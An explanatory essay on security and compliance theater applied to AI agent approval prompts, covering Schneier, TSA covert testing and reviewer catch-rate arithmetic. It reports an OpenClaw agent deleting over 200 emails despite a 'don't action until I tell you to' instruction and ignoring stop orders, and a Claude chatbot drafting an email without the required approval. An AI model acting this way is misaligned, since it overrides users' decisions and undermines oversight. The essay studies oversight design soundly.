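# Security theater, compliance theater and AI agent approval prompts

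## What is security theater, and what is an agent's approval prompt?

Security theater is a measure that makes people feel safer while doing little or nothing to protect them. The security technologist Bruce Schneier introduced the phrase in 2003, and it caught on as a description of the airport checks that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Critics have since applied it to software and, lately, to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, for example to run commands or send email. Many agents ask a person to allow or refuse an action before they take it, and this request is called an approval prompt. Critics say people click "allow" without looking, so the prompt protects nobody but still creates a record that somebody agreed.

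### Feeling secure and being secure

Schneier defined security theater in his book *Beyond Fear*, in a passage reproduced in Popik's *Security Theater*, a page on the history of the phrase. Schneier says that a countermeasure should give people a feeling of security in addition to the reality, but that some "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality", and he calls those theater. A measure can therefore comfort people without being theater, as a good lock does when it reassures the owner and also keeps burglars out.

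Schneier's later definitions differ slightly. In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) describes measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security at all, such as having guards in office lobbies check that each visitor has a photo ID, although nobody has explained what harm that prevents. Two years earlier, he had defined theater by its purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". A measure's effect may not match its purpose, since one designed in earnest may do nothing and one meant for show may stop the occasional thief. Effect is the better basis for an argument because outsiders can measure it, whereas motives are hard to prove.

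The definition rests on the distinction Schneier drew in *The Feeling and Reality of Security* (2008) between feeling secure and being secure. Either can occur without the other, so there are four combinations. A household with a working burglar alarm feels safe and is safe. A household that bought a useless box from a charlatan feels safe but is not, and security theater falls into this category. A nervous passenger on an ordinary flight is safe but does not feel it; Schneier's own example is people who fear flying and drive instead. Someone who hurries through a car park where thieves have robbed several people that month feels unsafe and is unsafe.

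Schneier thinks experience closes the gap between feeling and reality when people have enough good and bad examples to judge by and not too much emotion in the way. Crime figures will show fairly soon that the charlatan's alarm doesn't work. But if there were no terrorist attacks before or after a new defence was introduced, the public can't tell from that whether it works. An agent's user can be in much the same position. A hundred approved commands with no damage may mean that the prompts work, or that none of the commands was dangerous.

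### When reassurance is worth having

Schneier thought security theater was sometimes worthwhile. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) starts with a maternity ward where every baby wore a radio tag that set off an alarm at the door. Abductions from American hospitals were very rare: he counted about 233 in 22 years, with some 4 million births a year, or one baby in 375,000. By comparison, one in 145 died in infancy. He concluded that the bracelets were there mainly to calm mothers, whose babies the staff kept taking away for tests, and that they were a reasonable purchase at their low cost.

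Tamper-resistant drug packaging is his other main case. Manufacturers introduced it in the 1980s, after some highly publicized poisonings. Schneier regards it as largely theater, because a poisoner can still push a syringe through the seal, or open and reseal the package well enough to fool an unwary buyer. But the public's fear was far greater than the danger, and the seals brought that fear closer to the actual risk.

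The defence holds only where people are more afraid than they have reason to be, because reassurance then corrects an error. If they are already too confident, reassurance makes the error worse, and Schneier says that this is how theater is usually used. Theater also takes money, time and concentration. By the same reasoning, an approval prompt that only reassures would be justified for users who overestimate the danger of giving an agent their files, but not for users who underestimate it.

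### Theater for an examiner

The 2007 essay also considers juries as an audience for security theater. If a hospital declines to buy bracelets and a family sues, the hospital may have the statistics on its side, but the jury will also hear from a weeping mother. Schneier writes that in such a case, security theater gives real protection against the legal threat. That protects the hospital, but the baby's risk may not have changed.

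Compliance theater consists of policies, training, audits or records that satisfy an examiner, such as an auditor, a regulator or a court, while doing little to change conduct. An annual course that employees click through in ten minutes so that the company can produce their certificates would be an example if their behaviour stays the same. Compliance theater is more durable than theater aimed at the public because it works even if nobody inside the company feels safer. Everyone involved may know that the course is useless and still have a sound reason to keep it, because it satisfies the examiner.

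### One approval prompt, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, which writes and runs software on her computer, to install a package that a colleague has sent. The language model inside the agent cannot run anything itself, so it produces a tool call, a structured request to run a particular command, such as "python3 setup.py". A surrounding program, often called the harness, receives the request. If the command needs approval, the harness shows it to the programmer before running it, with two buttons, allow and deny. If she allows it, the harness runs the command and returns the output to the model. If she denies it, the harness returns the refusal to the model, which must try something else or stop. The harness can then log the request and her answer.

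The check can sit outside the harness. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a proxy, software that stands between the agent and the outside services it uses and applies the user's permission rules before it forwards a call. Wherever the check sits, the pause must come before the action. If an agent asks only after it has taken an irreversible step, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes the exchange as "notification rather than control".

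The programmer may also know less than she thinks about what she is approving. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains, and the prompt does not show the script. The example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, 31 of which involved prompts with too little information to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that the information a person needs to judge an action may lie outside the action itself.

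A prompt can serve four functions, and one click may serve several at once. The most obvious function is to prevent harm, for example when a person sees that a command would erase a folder and refuses it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes this as the usual design across agent frameworks, in which software sorts the proposed actions and pauses the risky ones for a human.

A prompt can also let users decide questions whose right answer depends on the person. In a simulated day that Yan wrote for study participants, the assistant proposes adding $12 of travel insurance that nobody asked for but some travellers would want. How risky an action is can also be partly a matter of opinion. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for Turan reached only moderate agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

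The prompt can also reassure a user, who may be more willing to give an agent access to her mailbox if she is told it will ask for her approval. Its last function is to create a record of that approval. In TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a product manager at Yubico, which sells hardware security keys, puts this function first and argues that the hard problem is proving that a specific human approved a high-consequence action.

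If the user approves everything unread, an approval prompt still provides reassurance and a record, but it doesn't protect against harm or give the user a real choice. The company that keeps the log may therefore see the prompt as a success, while a critic who asks what it stopped may see it as theater.

### Other ways to give permission

An agent can also get its permissions without asking at every step. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, July 2026) surveyed 21 permission systems proposed by researchers and compared them with five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. Because the commercial products are closed, Michael and Roesner could only test them as users. They did this over a few weeks in May and June, so their findings on those five agents are a snapshot of that period.

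Suppose an agent proposes to delete an email. Under per-action approval, the user decides then whether to allow that deletion. Under a standing rule, the user has already decided about a whole class of actions, for instance that the agent may never delete anything, and the software applies that decision without asking again. A standing rule that permits a class of actions is called an allow rule. With an automated reviewer, a model evaluates the deletion instead of the user, who may not learn that it was proposed. Standing rules and automated reviewers demand less of the user than per-action prompts, but a rule may fit a later case badly, and a reviewing model can make mistakes that are hard to see.

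Commercial agents ask for the user's approval more often than researchers' proposals do. Only three of the 21 proposals have the user decide whether actions comply as they come up, and two of those three turn her answers into rules for later requests. Four of the five commercial agents asked the user at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant approval in advance.

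When the products did not ask for approval, they tended to rely on a model's judgment or offer no setting at all. Codex had an automated reviewer that users could switch on, but only for all tools in a session together. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave the researchers no way to set permissions for that browser, and it accessed Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even though the setting was "Needs approval", and the browser's technical log showed that the request was tagged as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A draft is fairly harmless, but a user who trusted the setting would have been mistaken about what the software did. Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents can create an appearance of control while reducing actual control.

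### An instruction is not a pause

An approval prompt can stop an action only if software enforces it. The harness or the proxy withholds the tool call until it receives an answer, regardless of what the model does. A user who only types "ask me first" into the conversation depends on the model to keep track of the instruction and follow it. Michael and Roesner's survey lists this arrangement as having no known enforcement, only "best-effort compliance from the agent".

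Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, discovered the difference in February 2026, when she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 messages from her main one. Screenshots she posted show her ordering it by instant message to stop, without effect (Krebs, 2026). She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

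Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, citing TechCrunch, reports Yue's explanation that the larger inbox triggered compaction. This is when the software condenses the earlier part of a conversation that has grown too long for the model to hold, and an instruction can be lost in the process. The account is her own diagnosis, but it fits what happened.

The incident is poor evidence that human approval of agents does not work, though people sometimes cite it as proof, because none of these accounts describes a prompt that Yue approved. Yan draws the narrower lesson that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Yue's orders to stop were also just messages that the model might or might not follow. If the mail tool had blocked every deletion until she clicked to approve it, it would not have mattered what the model had lost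 from its context.

### Who calls the prompts theater

Critics of enforced prompts make two separate arguments. The first is that prompts can't prevent data theft. Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, calls the security measures of other coding agents "mostly security theater" because an agent that can read private data, run code and reach the network has more ways to leak the data than any check can close. His own agent, Pi, runs every command without asking. His argument is mainly about stolen data, so a prompt could still be useful for catching honest mistakes, such as the loss of an inbox. The second argument is that people tire of reviewing prompts. grith, a security vendor, uses "approval theatre" for cases where a worn-out developer clicks without reviewing and the log records human consent. Turan calls a gate theater only if it raises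 so many alerts that people rubber-stamp them all. The newsletter Resilient Cyber uses "formality" instead, and cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of the prompts in its coding agent Claude Code, though the rate would also be high if nearly all the requests deserved approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Fatigue would make prompts less effective against both data theft and honest mistakes, and measuring how much requires knowing how many harmful actions people still stop.

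## What separates real protection from theater?

People who call a measure theater may be criticizing its intent, meaning that its sponsors adopted it for show, or its effect, meaning that it does not reduce harm. Often both are true, because sponsors who only want to look careful have little reason to check whether a measure works. But either can be true without the other, so people arguing about approval prompts need to say which they mean.

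### Intent and effect

"Scared Straight" programmes take young people who have begun to commit offences to meet inmates of high-security prisons, in the hope of frightening them out of crime. But *Juvenile delinquency, welfare, justice and therapeutic interventions*, an overview of how societies deal with young offenders, reports evidence that the visits may make participants more likely to reoffend. Schneier makes a similar point about security in *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, the first chapter of *Beyond Fear*, where he writes that well-intentioned people often recommend measures that do nothing or make matters worse.

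Carmakers lobbied hard for American seat belt laws because the laws would spare them the cost of airbags. According to Automotive Fleet's *An estimated 15000 saved by airbags in last 20 years*, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole signed an order in July 1984 that required airbags or automatic belts in new cars by 1989. She promised to withdraw it if states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear belts. Missouri's law carried a $5 penalty, according to LSU Law. Whatever the carmakers' motives, a belt protects the person wearing it, and national belt use rose from 13% when Dole signed the order to 79% some twenty years later. Much else changed in those years, so the laws can't account for the whole rise.

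Even a measure that is only appearance may have an effect. In *‘Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You’*, Nettle, Nott and Bateson (2012) put signs showing a pair of watching eyes above bicycle racks at three high-theft locations on a university campus. Reported thefts at those racks fell by 62% from the year before the signs to the year after, while thefts on the rest of the campus rose by 65%. The researchers concluded that the signs worked but sent thieves to other racks.

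Judging such measures by intent requires deciding whose intent counts. Dole, the carmakers and the state legislators wanted different things from the same seat belt laws. A company's reasons for an approval prompt can be just as mixed if its engineers hope to prevent accidents and its lawyers want a record. Judging by effect avoids this problem, because a tester can count thefts, or plant a harmful action and see whether the user refuses it. Intent still helps predict what a company will do, since one that wants only to look safe probably won't fix a measure that fails.

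### Five criteria

Effect is easier to test than intent, but it isn't easy. Schneier's chapter points out that security is often invisible when it works, even to the people who run it, because nobody can list the attacks that never came. Good evidence that a measure protects people therefore has to meet some conditions:

1. The people responsible for the measure name a harm and a path by which the measure stops it.
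2. They measure its effect against what would have happened without it.
3. They put it through tests that it could fail, run by someone with no stake in a pass.
4. They change it when it fails.
5. They make no public claim stronger than the measured effect.

Nobody can judge whether a protection works without knowing which harm it is meant to prevent. "The prompt keeps you in control" is too vague to test, so a better claim is "the prompt stops the agent from deleting mail you want to keep." That claim holds only if the harness blocks the deletion until the user responds, the prompt shows which messages would be deleted, the user reads it, recognises the mistake and refuses, and the harness then cancels the deletion. The mail is lost if any of these steps fails.

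*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a more general account of what a person overseeing a system needs: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, command of their own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job properly. The last condition concerns the intent of the person checking, regardless of why the company installed the check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on these conditions and suggests that designers can encourage the right intentions by making the work motivating and satisfying.

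The 62% fall in bicycle thefts at the racks with signs doesn't show how many thefts the signs prevented, because some thieves may have moved to other racks, where thefts rose by 65%. Comparing the fall with the rise would make the signs look even more effective, but it would count each displaced theft twice, once as a theft prevented and once as a theft that signs would have prevented. We would need the number of thefts behind each percentage to tell whether theft fell across the whole campus. Nettle and colleagues also chose places with high levels of theft, where some fall was likely anyway because a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one. Approval prompts can also displace harm. After a refusal, an agent may try another command that does the same damage, and if the user approves it, the first refusal hasn't prevented the damage.

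A test that only checks whether a measure exists can't show whether it works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says evaluators of human oversight should measure whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, how heavy the mental load is and whether the system recovers, "not merely the presence of an approval widget". One suitable method is a seeded test, in which the tester plants a known threat among ordinary cases and sees whether the check stops it. The tester should be independent because someone who needs the measure to pass can choose easy threats, warn the participants or withhold a bad result, and may do some of this without meaning to cheat.

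Test results also go out of date. Attackers adapt, agents acquire new tools, and users who read the first ten prompts may not read the next thousand. The owners' response to a failure therefore matters too. If they learn that a prompt fails to stop most harmful file transfers and leave it unchanged, they are keeping it for some other reason. Removing it may be the right change.

Public claims about a check need limits because theater makes people feel safe without making them safe. Users who know that a check is weak can keep backups or withhold a password. It is easy to overclaim without noticing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) credits approval prompts with strong security guarantees because a person must explicitly consent to every sensitive action, but almost immediately adds that users become "OK-button machines". An enforced prompt guarantees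 that somebody clicked, but how much harm the click prevents has to be measured.

A measure that falls short of these criteria may still work but be untested. Calling it "theater" requires evidence that it has little or no effect.

### Is the protection worth its cost?

Schneier's chapter sets out five questions for judging any countermeasure: what assets you are trying to protect, what the risks to them are, how well the measure reduces those risks, what other risks it creates, and what costs and trade-offs it imposes. He adds that the answers help you decide whether the measure is worth it, because even an effective measure may not justify its costs and trade-offs.

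For an agent with access to a mailbox, the asset is the mail and the risk is that the agent deletes or forwards the wrong messages. Those two answers name the harm, and answering the question about reducing the risk requires measuring the effect. Schneier wants that effect judged in real situations against real attackers, not from the manufacturer's literature. His last two questions cover the harm and expense that the measure itself causes, which the five criteria leave out. His questions don't cover who should do the testing or what should happen after a failure.

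For agents, the five questions have to cover accidents as well as attacks. Schneier's chapter restricts security to intentional attacks and calls protection against accidents "safety", though he concedes that the line is in some ways arbitrary. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes an inbox has caused an accident without any attacker. The questions work for both, but the answers may differ, since a prompt that catches an honest mistake may fail against an attacker who has made a harmful request look routine.

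The costs and benefits fit into one line of arithmetic:

Net benefit = (N × s × L) − F − T − D

N is the number of harmful actions the agent proposes over some period, such as a month. If it proposes none, a reviewer has nothing to stop. The variable s is the share of those actions stopped only because of the measure. It excludes actions that another safeguard would have blocked and actions that the agent completes by another route. L is the average loss that the stopped actions would have caused. If a reviewer catches ten misfiled documents but misses one large bank transfer, averaging over all eleven would overstate the loss prevented.

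F is the value lost to false refusals, when the user gets wanted work late or not at all. T is the value of the time people spend on the prompts, including the time it takes to return to what they were doing. That time can add up quickly, because a single request to Claude Code to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*.

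D is the loss that results when the measure displaces a safer practice, and it is the easiest to forget. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes one such practice, information-flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and applies fixed rules about where it may go. Unlike a tired reviewer, these checks are not prone to human error, although the paper says they can replace human approval only for security purposes. If a company decides prompts are enough and never installs such checks, the losses the checks would have prevented count against the prompts. So do the losses of a user who lets the agent into her bank account only because it is supposed to ask first.

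L includes the whole loss, whoever bears it. A prompt might halve the harm and still leave users to bear the rest because they clicked "allow", so we should ask separately whether the prompt protects and who bears the remaining loss. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people's sense of responsibility for a drone crash, also ties the design of oversight to its goal. If the goal is to prevent harm, overseers need to understand the situation and be able to change the outcome.

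### Why an approval rate cannot settle the matter

The number of times users click "allow" doesn't show whether they are catching harmful actions, though companies can easily count it and critics like to quote it. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 prompts, of which 5 are for harmful actions. A careful reviewer refuses all 5, along with 10 harmless actions by mistake, and approves the other 985. A careless reviewer who refuses 15 prompts at random also approves 985.

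| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions refused, of 5 | 5 | 0.075 |
| Harmless actions refused, of 995 | 10 | 14.925 |
| Approval rate | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 1.5% |
| False refusal rate | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless actions they stop. The careless reviewer refuses 1.5% of all actions, harmful or not, so they would stop an average of 0.075 harmful actions (5 × 0.015). At that rate, they would answer more than 13,000 prompts, on average, for each harmful action they stopped.

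The approval rate alone doesn't show how many harmful prompts a reviewer catches. It gives only the total refusal rate, which is h × c + (1 − h) × f, where h is the share of prompts that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false refusal rate. If h is 0.005, a reviewer who went from catching nothing to catching everything would lower the approval rate by only half a percentage point, and a small change in false refusals would hide that. The 93% approval rate for Claude Code has the same limitation.

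We can learn a little from an approval rate. A reviewer who approves every prompt stops none of the harmful ones. If we knew that 50 of the 1,000 prompts were harmful, we could also conclude that the 15 refusals stopped at most 30% of them. But an ordinary approval log doesn't show how many prompts were harmful, so we can't calculate that limit from the log alone.

Suppose, to use invented prices, that each harmful action would cost $200, each false refusal costs $5, and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour. The careful reviewer, who spends ten seconds on each prompt, prevents $1,000 of losses at a cost of $50 in false refusals and $167 in time, for a net benefit of $783. The careless reviewer, who spends one second on each, prevents an average of $15 of losses at a cost of $74.60 in false refusals and $16.70 in time, for a net loss of about $76. If another safeguard would have blocked four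 of the five harmful actions anyway, the careful reviewer's work would be just as good, but her refusals would save only $200, leaving a net loss of $17.

### Claims that no evidence could refute

No evidence could disprove the claim that an agent without prompts is insecure, which defenders of prompts might make in reply to the arithmetic. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), by Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, explains why. A break-in shows that a system was insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack may still come. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that everyone without measure X is insecure, since that would take a case that lacks X and is known to be secure. Herley says he used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but anyone who thinks such passwords unsafe can reply that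 he has been lucky so far.

By contrast, one successful attack can refute the claim that a measure is enough to keep people safe. Herley infers that security advice can only accumulate, because a new attack is a reason to add a measure but no observation is a reason to remove one. Nobody could follow the resulting advice on passwords. A person with 100 accounts and a different strong password for each would have to memorise about 4,525 random bits, which is like learning the first 1,362 digits of pi. Workplace safety has a similar "ratchet effect", according to myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, because organisations find it easier to add safety activities than to drop them.

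Experts struggle with even small questions of this kind. In his 2016 talk *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley recalls the dispute over whether websites should hide passwords behind dots as users type them. In June 2009 Schneier agreed with a proposal to stop hiding them. After a week of furious argument online, he wrote that he had probably been wrong.

Even the milder claim that a measure improves security can be hard to disprove. If people with the measure and people without it fare equally well, its defenders can reasonably give three explanations. The measure may help only in an emergency, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. Attackers may be ignoring the weakness it protects only because another way in is easier for now. Or the attack may be so rare that a fair comparison would take millions of users and several years.

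Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. The claim "prompts make agents safer" might become "if an agent tries to email a customer list to an outside address, and the prompt shows both the address and the attachment, fewer lists will leave the company than without the prompt." If just as many leave, the claim is false. A seeded test creates those conditions on purpose, so nobody has to wait for a real incident. Herley's proposal strengthens the case for tests that a measure could fail, and also requires the sponsor to say beforehand what failure would look like.

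For the same three reasons, critics also can't prove that prompts are theater by showing that users with and without them seem to suffer equally few disasters. Zechner's point that data can leak in many ways is a good argument that prompts are not enough, and a single leak past a prompt would support it. But finding out whether prompts stop some leaks requires comparing leaks with and without prompts.

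### Activity and outcome

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", the activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from "the safety of work", the actual prevention of injury. They argue that organisations tend to show evidence of the activities in place of evidence of prevention, which is extremely difficult to measure. For an AI agent, the approval log is evidence of safety work, while evidence of the safety of work would be a count of the harmful actions that the approvals prevented.

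The two researchers explained the connection to a group of Australian workplace inspectors in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (2020). A company gives new workers an induction because it expects this to change what they know, which should change how they act on site and make the site safer. People can reasonably disagree about whether each step happens. If workers don't read the method statement for a job, it can't change how they do the work. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop.

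Rae gave the inspectors three reasons why organisations do such things anyway. They want to demonstrate safety to outsiders, to show themselves that they care, and to keep a management system running. None of these reasons requires cynicism, which makes the account more useful than a charge of bad faith. It also fits the findings of *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019), which reports that safety professionals often could not state an objective for their tasks, and so could not name the harm those tasks were meant to prevent.

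The distinction matters to the criteria mainly because it explains why a test must measure harm. Inspectors check paperwork partly because the work itself is too scattered and changes too much from day to day for them to watch, and companies learn to produce the paperwork. A company could similarly satisfy a customer's auditor with a million logged approvals.

But Rae and Provan also argue that safety work may be necessary even when it prevents no injury, which is a problem for anyone who judges it only by effect. They reason that a firm that did no safety work could not convince its stakeholders that it was doing enough, and so could not stay in business. A bank might likewise refuse to use an agent that kept no record of approvals. Keeping the record would then benefit the company that sells the agent, and perhaps the bank, but that benefit should be counted separately from protection.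 The sponsors make no false claim about protection if they give this benefit as their reason for the prompt, but it is a problem if they offer the record as proof that the prompt prevents harm.

### When a weak measure is worth keeping

A prompt that misses nearly every harmful action can still be better than none if the possible loss is very large. At the prices used above, the careless reviewer costs about $91 per 1,000 prompts and stops 0.075 harmful actions, so he breaks even when the average harmful action would cost about $1,200. If it would cost $10,000, his reviews are worth $750, far more than the $91 they cost.

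Weak measures can also give stronger protection when combined. Two checks that each miss half of all harmful actions will together miss only a quarter if they fail independently. Two approval prompts shown to the same tired person are unlikely to fail independently, but a prompt and a fixed rule might.

How much effort a security measure takes depends on how often people have to repeat it. Herley contrasts a cryptographic method, where most of the effort goes into analysing and building it once, with password rules, which take effort from every user repeatedly. If the method turns out to be unnecessary, little further effort is wasted, but unnecessary password rules waste people's time for as long as they are in force. Approval prompts are closer to password rules, while an automatic background filter is closer to the cryptographic method. A prompt that takes a second of attention is trivial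 on its own, but not when an agent shows hundreds a day. The repetition can also make the prompts that matter less effective by causing fatigue, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* also warns about. Provan (2020), in *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, similarly argues that workplace procedures that contribute nothing to safe work can increase risk by souring people's attitudes.

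If a weak prompt displaces a stronger control, the loss can outweigh everything counted so far. When each harmful action loses $10,000, the careless reviewer's net value is about $659 per 1,000 prompts. Suppose a fixed rule would have stopped four of the five harmful actions, but the company left it out because a human was already approving everything. The rule would have prevented $40,000 of losses, before its own costs. The prompt is still better than nothing, but the company could have had the rule. A weak prompt is therefore worth keeping if its costs stay small over many repetitions, its users know how weak it is, and nobody has treated it as a reason to omit a stronger control.

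## How was airport screening tested, and what did the tests show?

Airport checkpoints are one of the few places where a government has tested the charge of security theater by trying to sneak weapons through. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers and bags. Auditors working for the inspector general, the internal watchdog of TSA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), pose as travelers and try to carry mock bombs and banned weapons past the screeners. In *Frustrated Travelers*, his Senate testimony as inspector general, Roth (2016) counts eight such audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004.

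### The 67 failures

In the best-known result, screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, according to *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), published by ABC News on June 1, 2015. The figure came from officials familiar with Inspector General Roth's report. The report stayed classified, and in public Roth said only that the results were "troubling and disappointing". In one test an undercover agent set off the metal detector, and the screener who then patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

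Screeners caught three of 70 attempts, or 4.3%. If the 70 had been a random sample of many similar attempts, the overall catch rate would probably be between 1% and 12%. The sample is small, but it is large enough to rule out a respectable catch rate. Screeners who really caught a quarter of such items would catch three or fewer in 70 attempts only about four times in a million.

But the sample wasn't random, because the auditors chose where to go and what to hide. The public doesn't know which items they carried or how well they hid them. The figure therefore applies to people trying to beat the checkpoint, and is of little use for estimating how often screeners would miss a knife in a traveler's coat pocket. It also doesn't include a false refusal rate or separate the machines' errors from the screeners'.

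In 2013, TSA administrator John Pistole had already complained about the difficulty of such tests, telling a House hearing that the testers were "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the protocols were. His objection fits the 2015 round poorly, though it would be reasonable for a test that only an insider could pass. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*, a critique of how the agency tests itself, reports that Roth told Congress the 2015 auditors had no "specialized background or training". They may still have known more about checkpoints than a stranger would.

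DHS responded by ordering changes to screening procedures and new training for every screener and supervisor, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The most recent round of testing described in CBS News' *A security warning, buried* ended in a final report on November 1, 2025, which identified serious vulnerabilities at airports nationwide. That report is also classified and no pass rate has been made public, so people without a clearance can't compare the results with the 67 failures, and it is hard for them to tell whether the changes helped.

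### The guns that travelers forget

Screeners do find real weapons. The TSA counted more than 6,600 firearms at checkpoints in 2024, most of them loaded. Owners usually say they forgot the gun was there. Keeping a loaded pistol out of an aircraft cabin still has some value, since the gun could go off by accident or someone else could get hold of it.

The count doesn't refute the covert tests, however, because it leaves out the guns that screeners missed and so can't yield a catch rate. There is no good reason to apply the 4.3% catch rate from the 2015 tests, which would imply that travelers bring more than 150,000 guns to checkpoints every year. Testers hid their weapons where they thought screeners wouldn't look, while a traveler who forgets a pistol in a handbag hasn't tried to hide it. To learn how many forgotten guns get through, the TSA would have to plant ordinary handguns in ordinary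 bags without trying to hide them.

### Tests by colleagues and tests by strangers

The TSA also runs its own covert tests. For years, staff at each airport ran most of them, recruiting people to carry prohibited items through the lanes about 6,500 times a year nationwide. In fiscal year 2015, the agency hired a contractor to run the same type of test at 40 airports. GAO reported that the results differed at most of these airports, and that screeners did worse against the contractor's testers than against the local ones. The size of the gap is secret, but it led the TSA to conclude that its earlier pass rates were probably too high.

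The most likely reason is that many local tests weren't really covert. Officials at 7 of the 10 airports that GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers the screeners didn't know. One small airport resorted to new hires, the National Guard and employees of the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration. Zenko adds that testers who feel some loyalty to the screeners may give themselves away unintentionally, and that people tip off staff far too often in both government and private testing. The security director at each airport was also responsible for the screeners whom the local tests graded, which is a practical reason to insist that testers have no stake in whether screeners pass.

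The gap narrowed when the contractor continued testing for another six months. TSA officials attributed this to closer contact with the airports about how to run their tests. They may well be right, but the gap would also narrow if screeners had learned to recognize the contractor's testers.

Outside examiners can be more lenient than an agency's own staff. Screeners must pass a certification test every year, and in 2010 the share who passed on the first attempt dipped after TSA staff took over the scoring from an outside contractor. The agency said its staff had allowed less flexibility than the contractor. A contractor that hopes for a renewal may, like the agency, have a stake in the results.

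Test results also depend heavily on whether people know they are being tested. In 2015, the year of the 67 failures, screeners passed every part of their certification at the first attempt nearly 95% of the time, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), a review of what the agency knew about its own effectiveness. They took the certification test at a computer or in a lane closed to passengers, and from 2015 they could have up to two practice runs before a hands-on part counted. Both results can be true because a screener can know how to pat somebody down and still do it carelessly on a busy morning, and because the covert tests also probed the machines and procedures.

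A test is also useful only if someone acts on the results. TSA headquarters wrote up the covert results every six months and recommended changes, but GAO found that it didn't require airports to make the changes or track whether they had. Zenko calls testing without such follow-up pointless. The TSA has since promised to follow up, and in April 2016 it began sending out testing teams from headquarters. By 2017 these teams were running about 4,000 tests a year alongside 8,000 local ones, so that the TSA could compare the two.

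### False bombs in real bags

With 6,500 covert tests a year across nearly 440 airports, the average airport had about 15 a year, and many screeners could go a long time without one. Threat image projection software tests them more often by inserting a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The operator is supposed to recognise the threat and call for a search. The system records what it inserted, so it can calculate each operator's catch rate, and anyone who falls below a target in a given month must take remedial training.

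The TSA says it does this for measurement and to keep operators attentive and practised at recognising things they rarely see. Someone who has looked at bags for years without finding a bomb has little reason to expect one in the next bag, and so becomes habituated. If the software may insert an image of one at any moment, the operator always has something to look for. Experimenters have since tested people who approve the work of AI agents in much the same way, by planting harmful actions among harmless ones.

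It is less clear how well threat image projection keeps screeners alert, because for years the TSA did little with the results. Nearly 14% of airports reported no results in fiscal year 2013. At some airports, new X-ray machines had arrived with incompatible software, and projection stayed off for an extended period. The TSA had never analysed the results nationally to see what training screeners needed, and GAO judged the data too incomplete to publish.

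Even complete scores can be misleading. The TSA may replace an image that nearly everybody catches with a harder one, so the average can fall even if screeners have not become worse. Projection also tests only the reading of X-rays, so an operator can have a perfect score while a colleague at the same checkpoint misses a device taped to someone's back.

### Watching passengers for fear

The TSA introduced its behavior detection program, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), across the country before it found out whether the program worked. Officers watched people at the checkpoint for signs of stress, fear or deception. They sent passengers who showed enough signs for extra screening and referred some of them to the police.

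The TSA's trials of the program in New England in 2003 and 2004 tested only whether airports could operate it. The TSA began rolling it out nationally in fiscal year 2007, and by 2012 the program had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports. The TSA had spent about $900 million on it by the time GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) examined the evidence.

The auditors reviewed four meta-analyses, which pooled the findings of more than 400 studies from 60 years of research. The meta-analyses showed that people who try to detect deception from behavior do no better than chance, or only slightly better. Of the 25 behavior detection officers the auditors interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs on their list were subjective. The rate at which officers picked out passengers also varied widely between airports.

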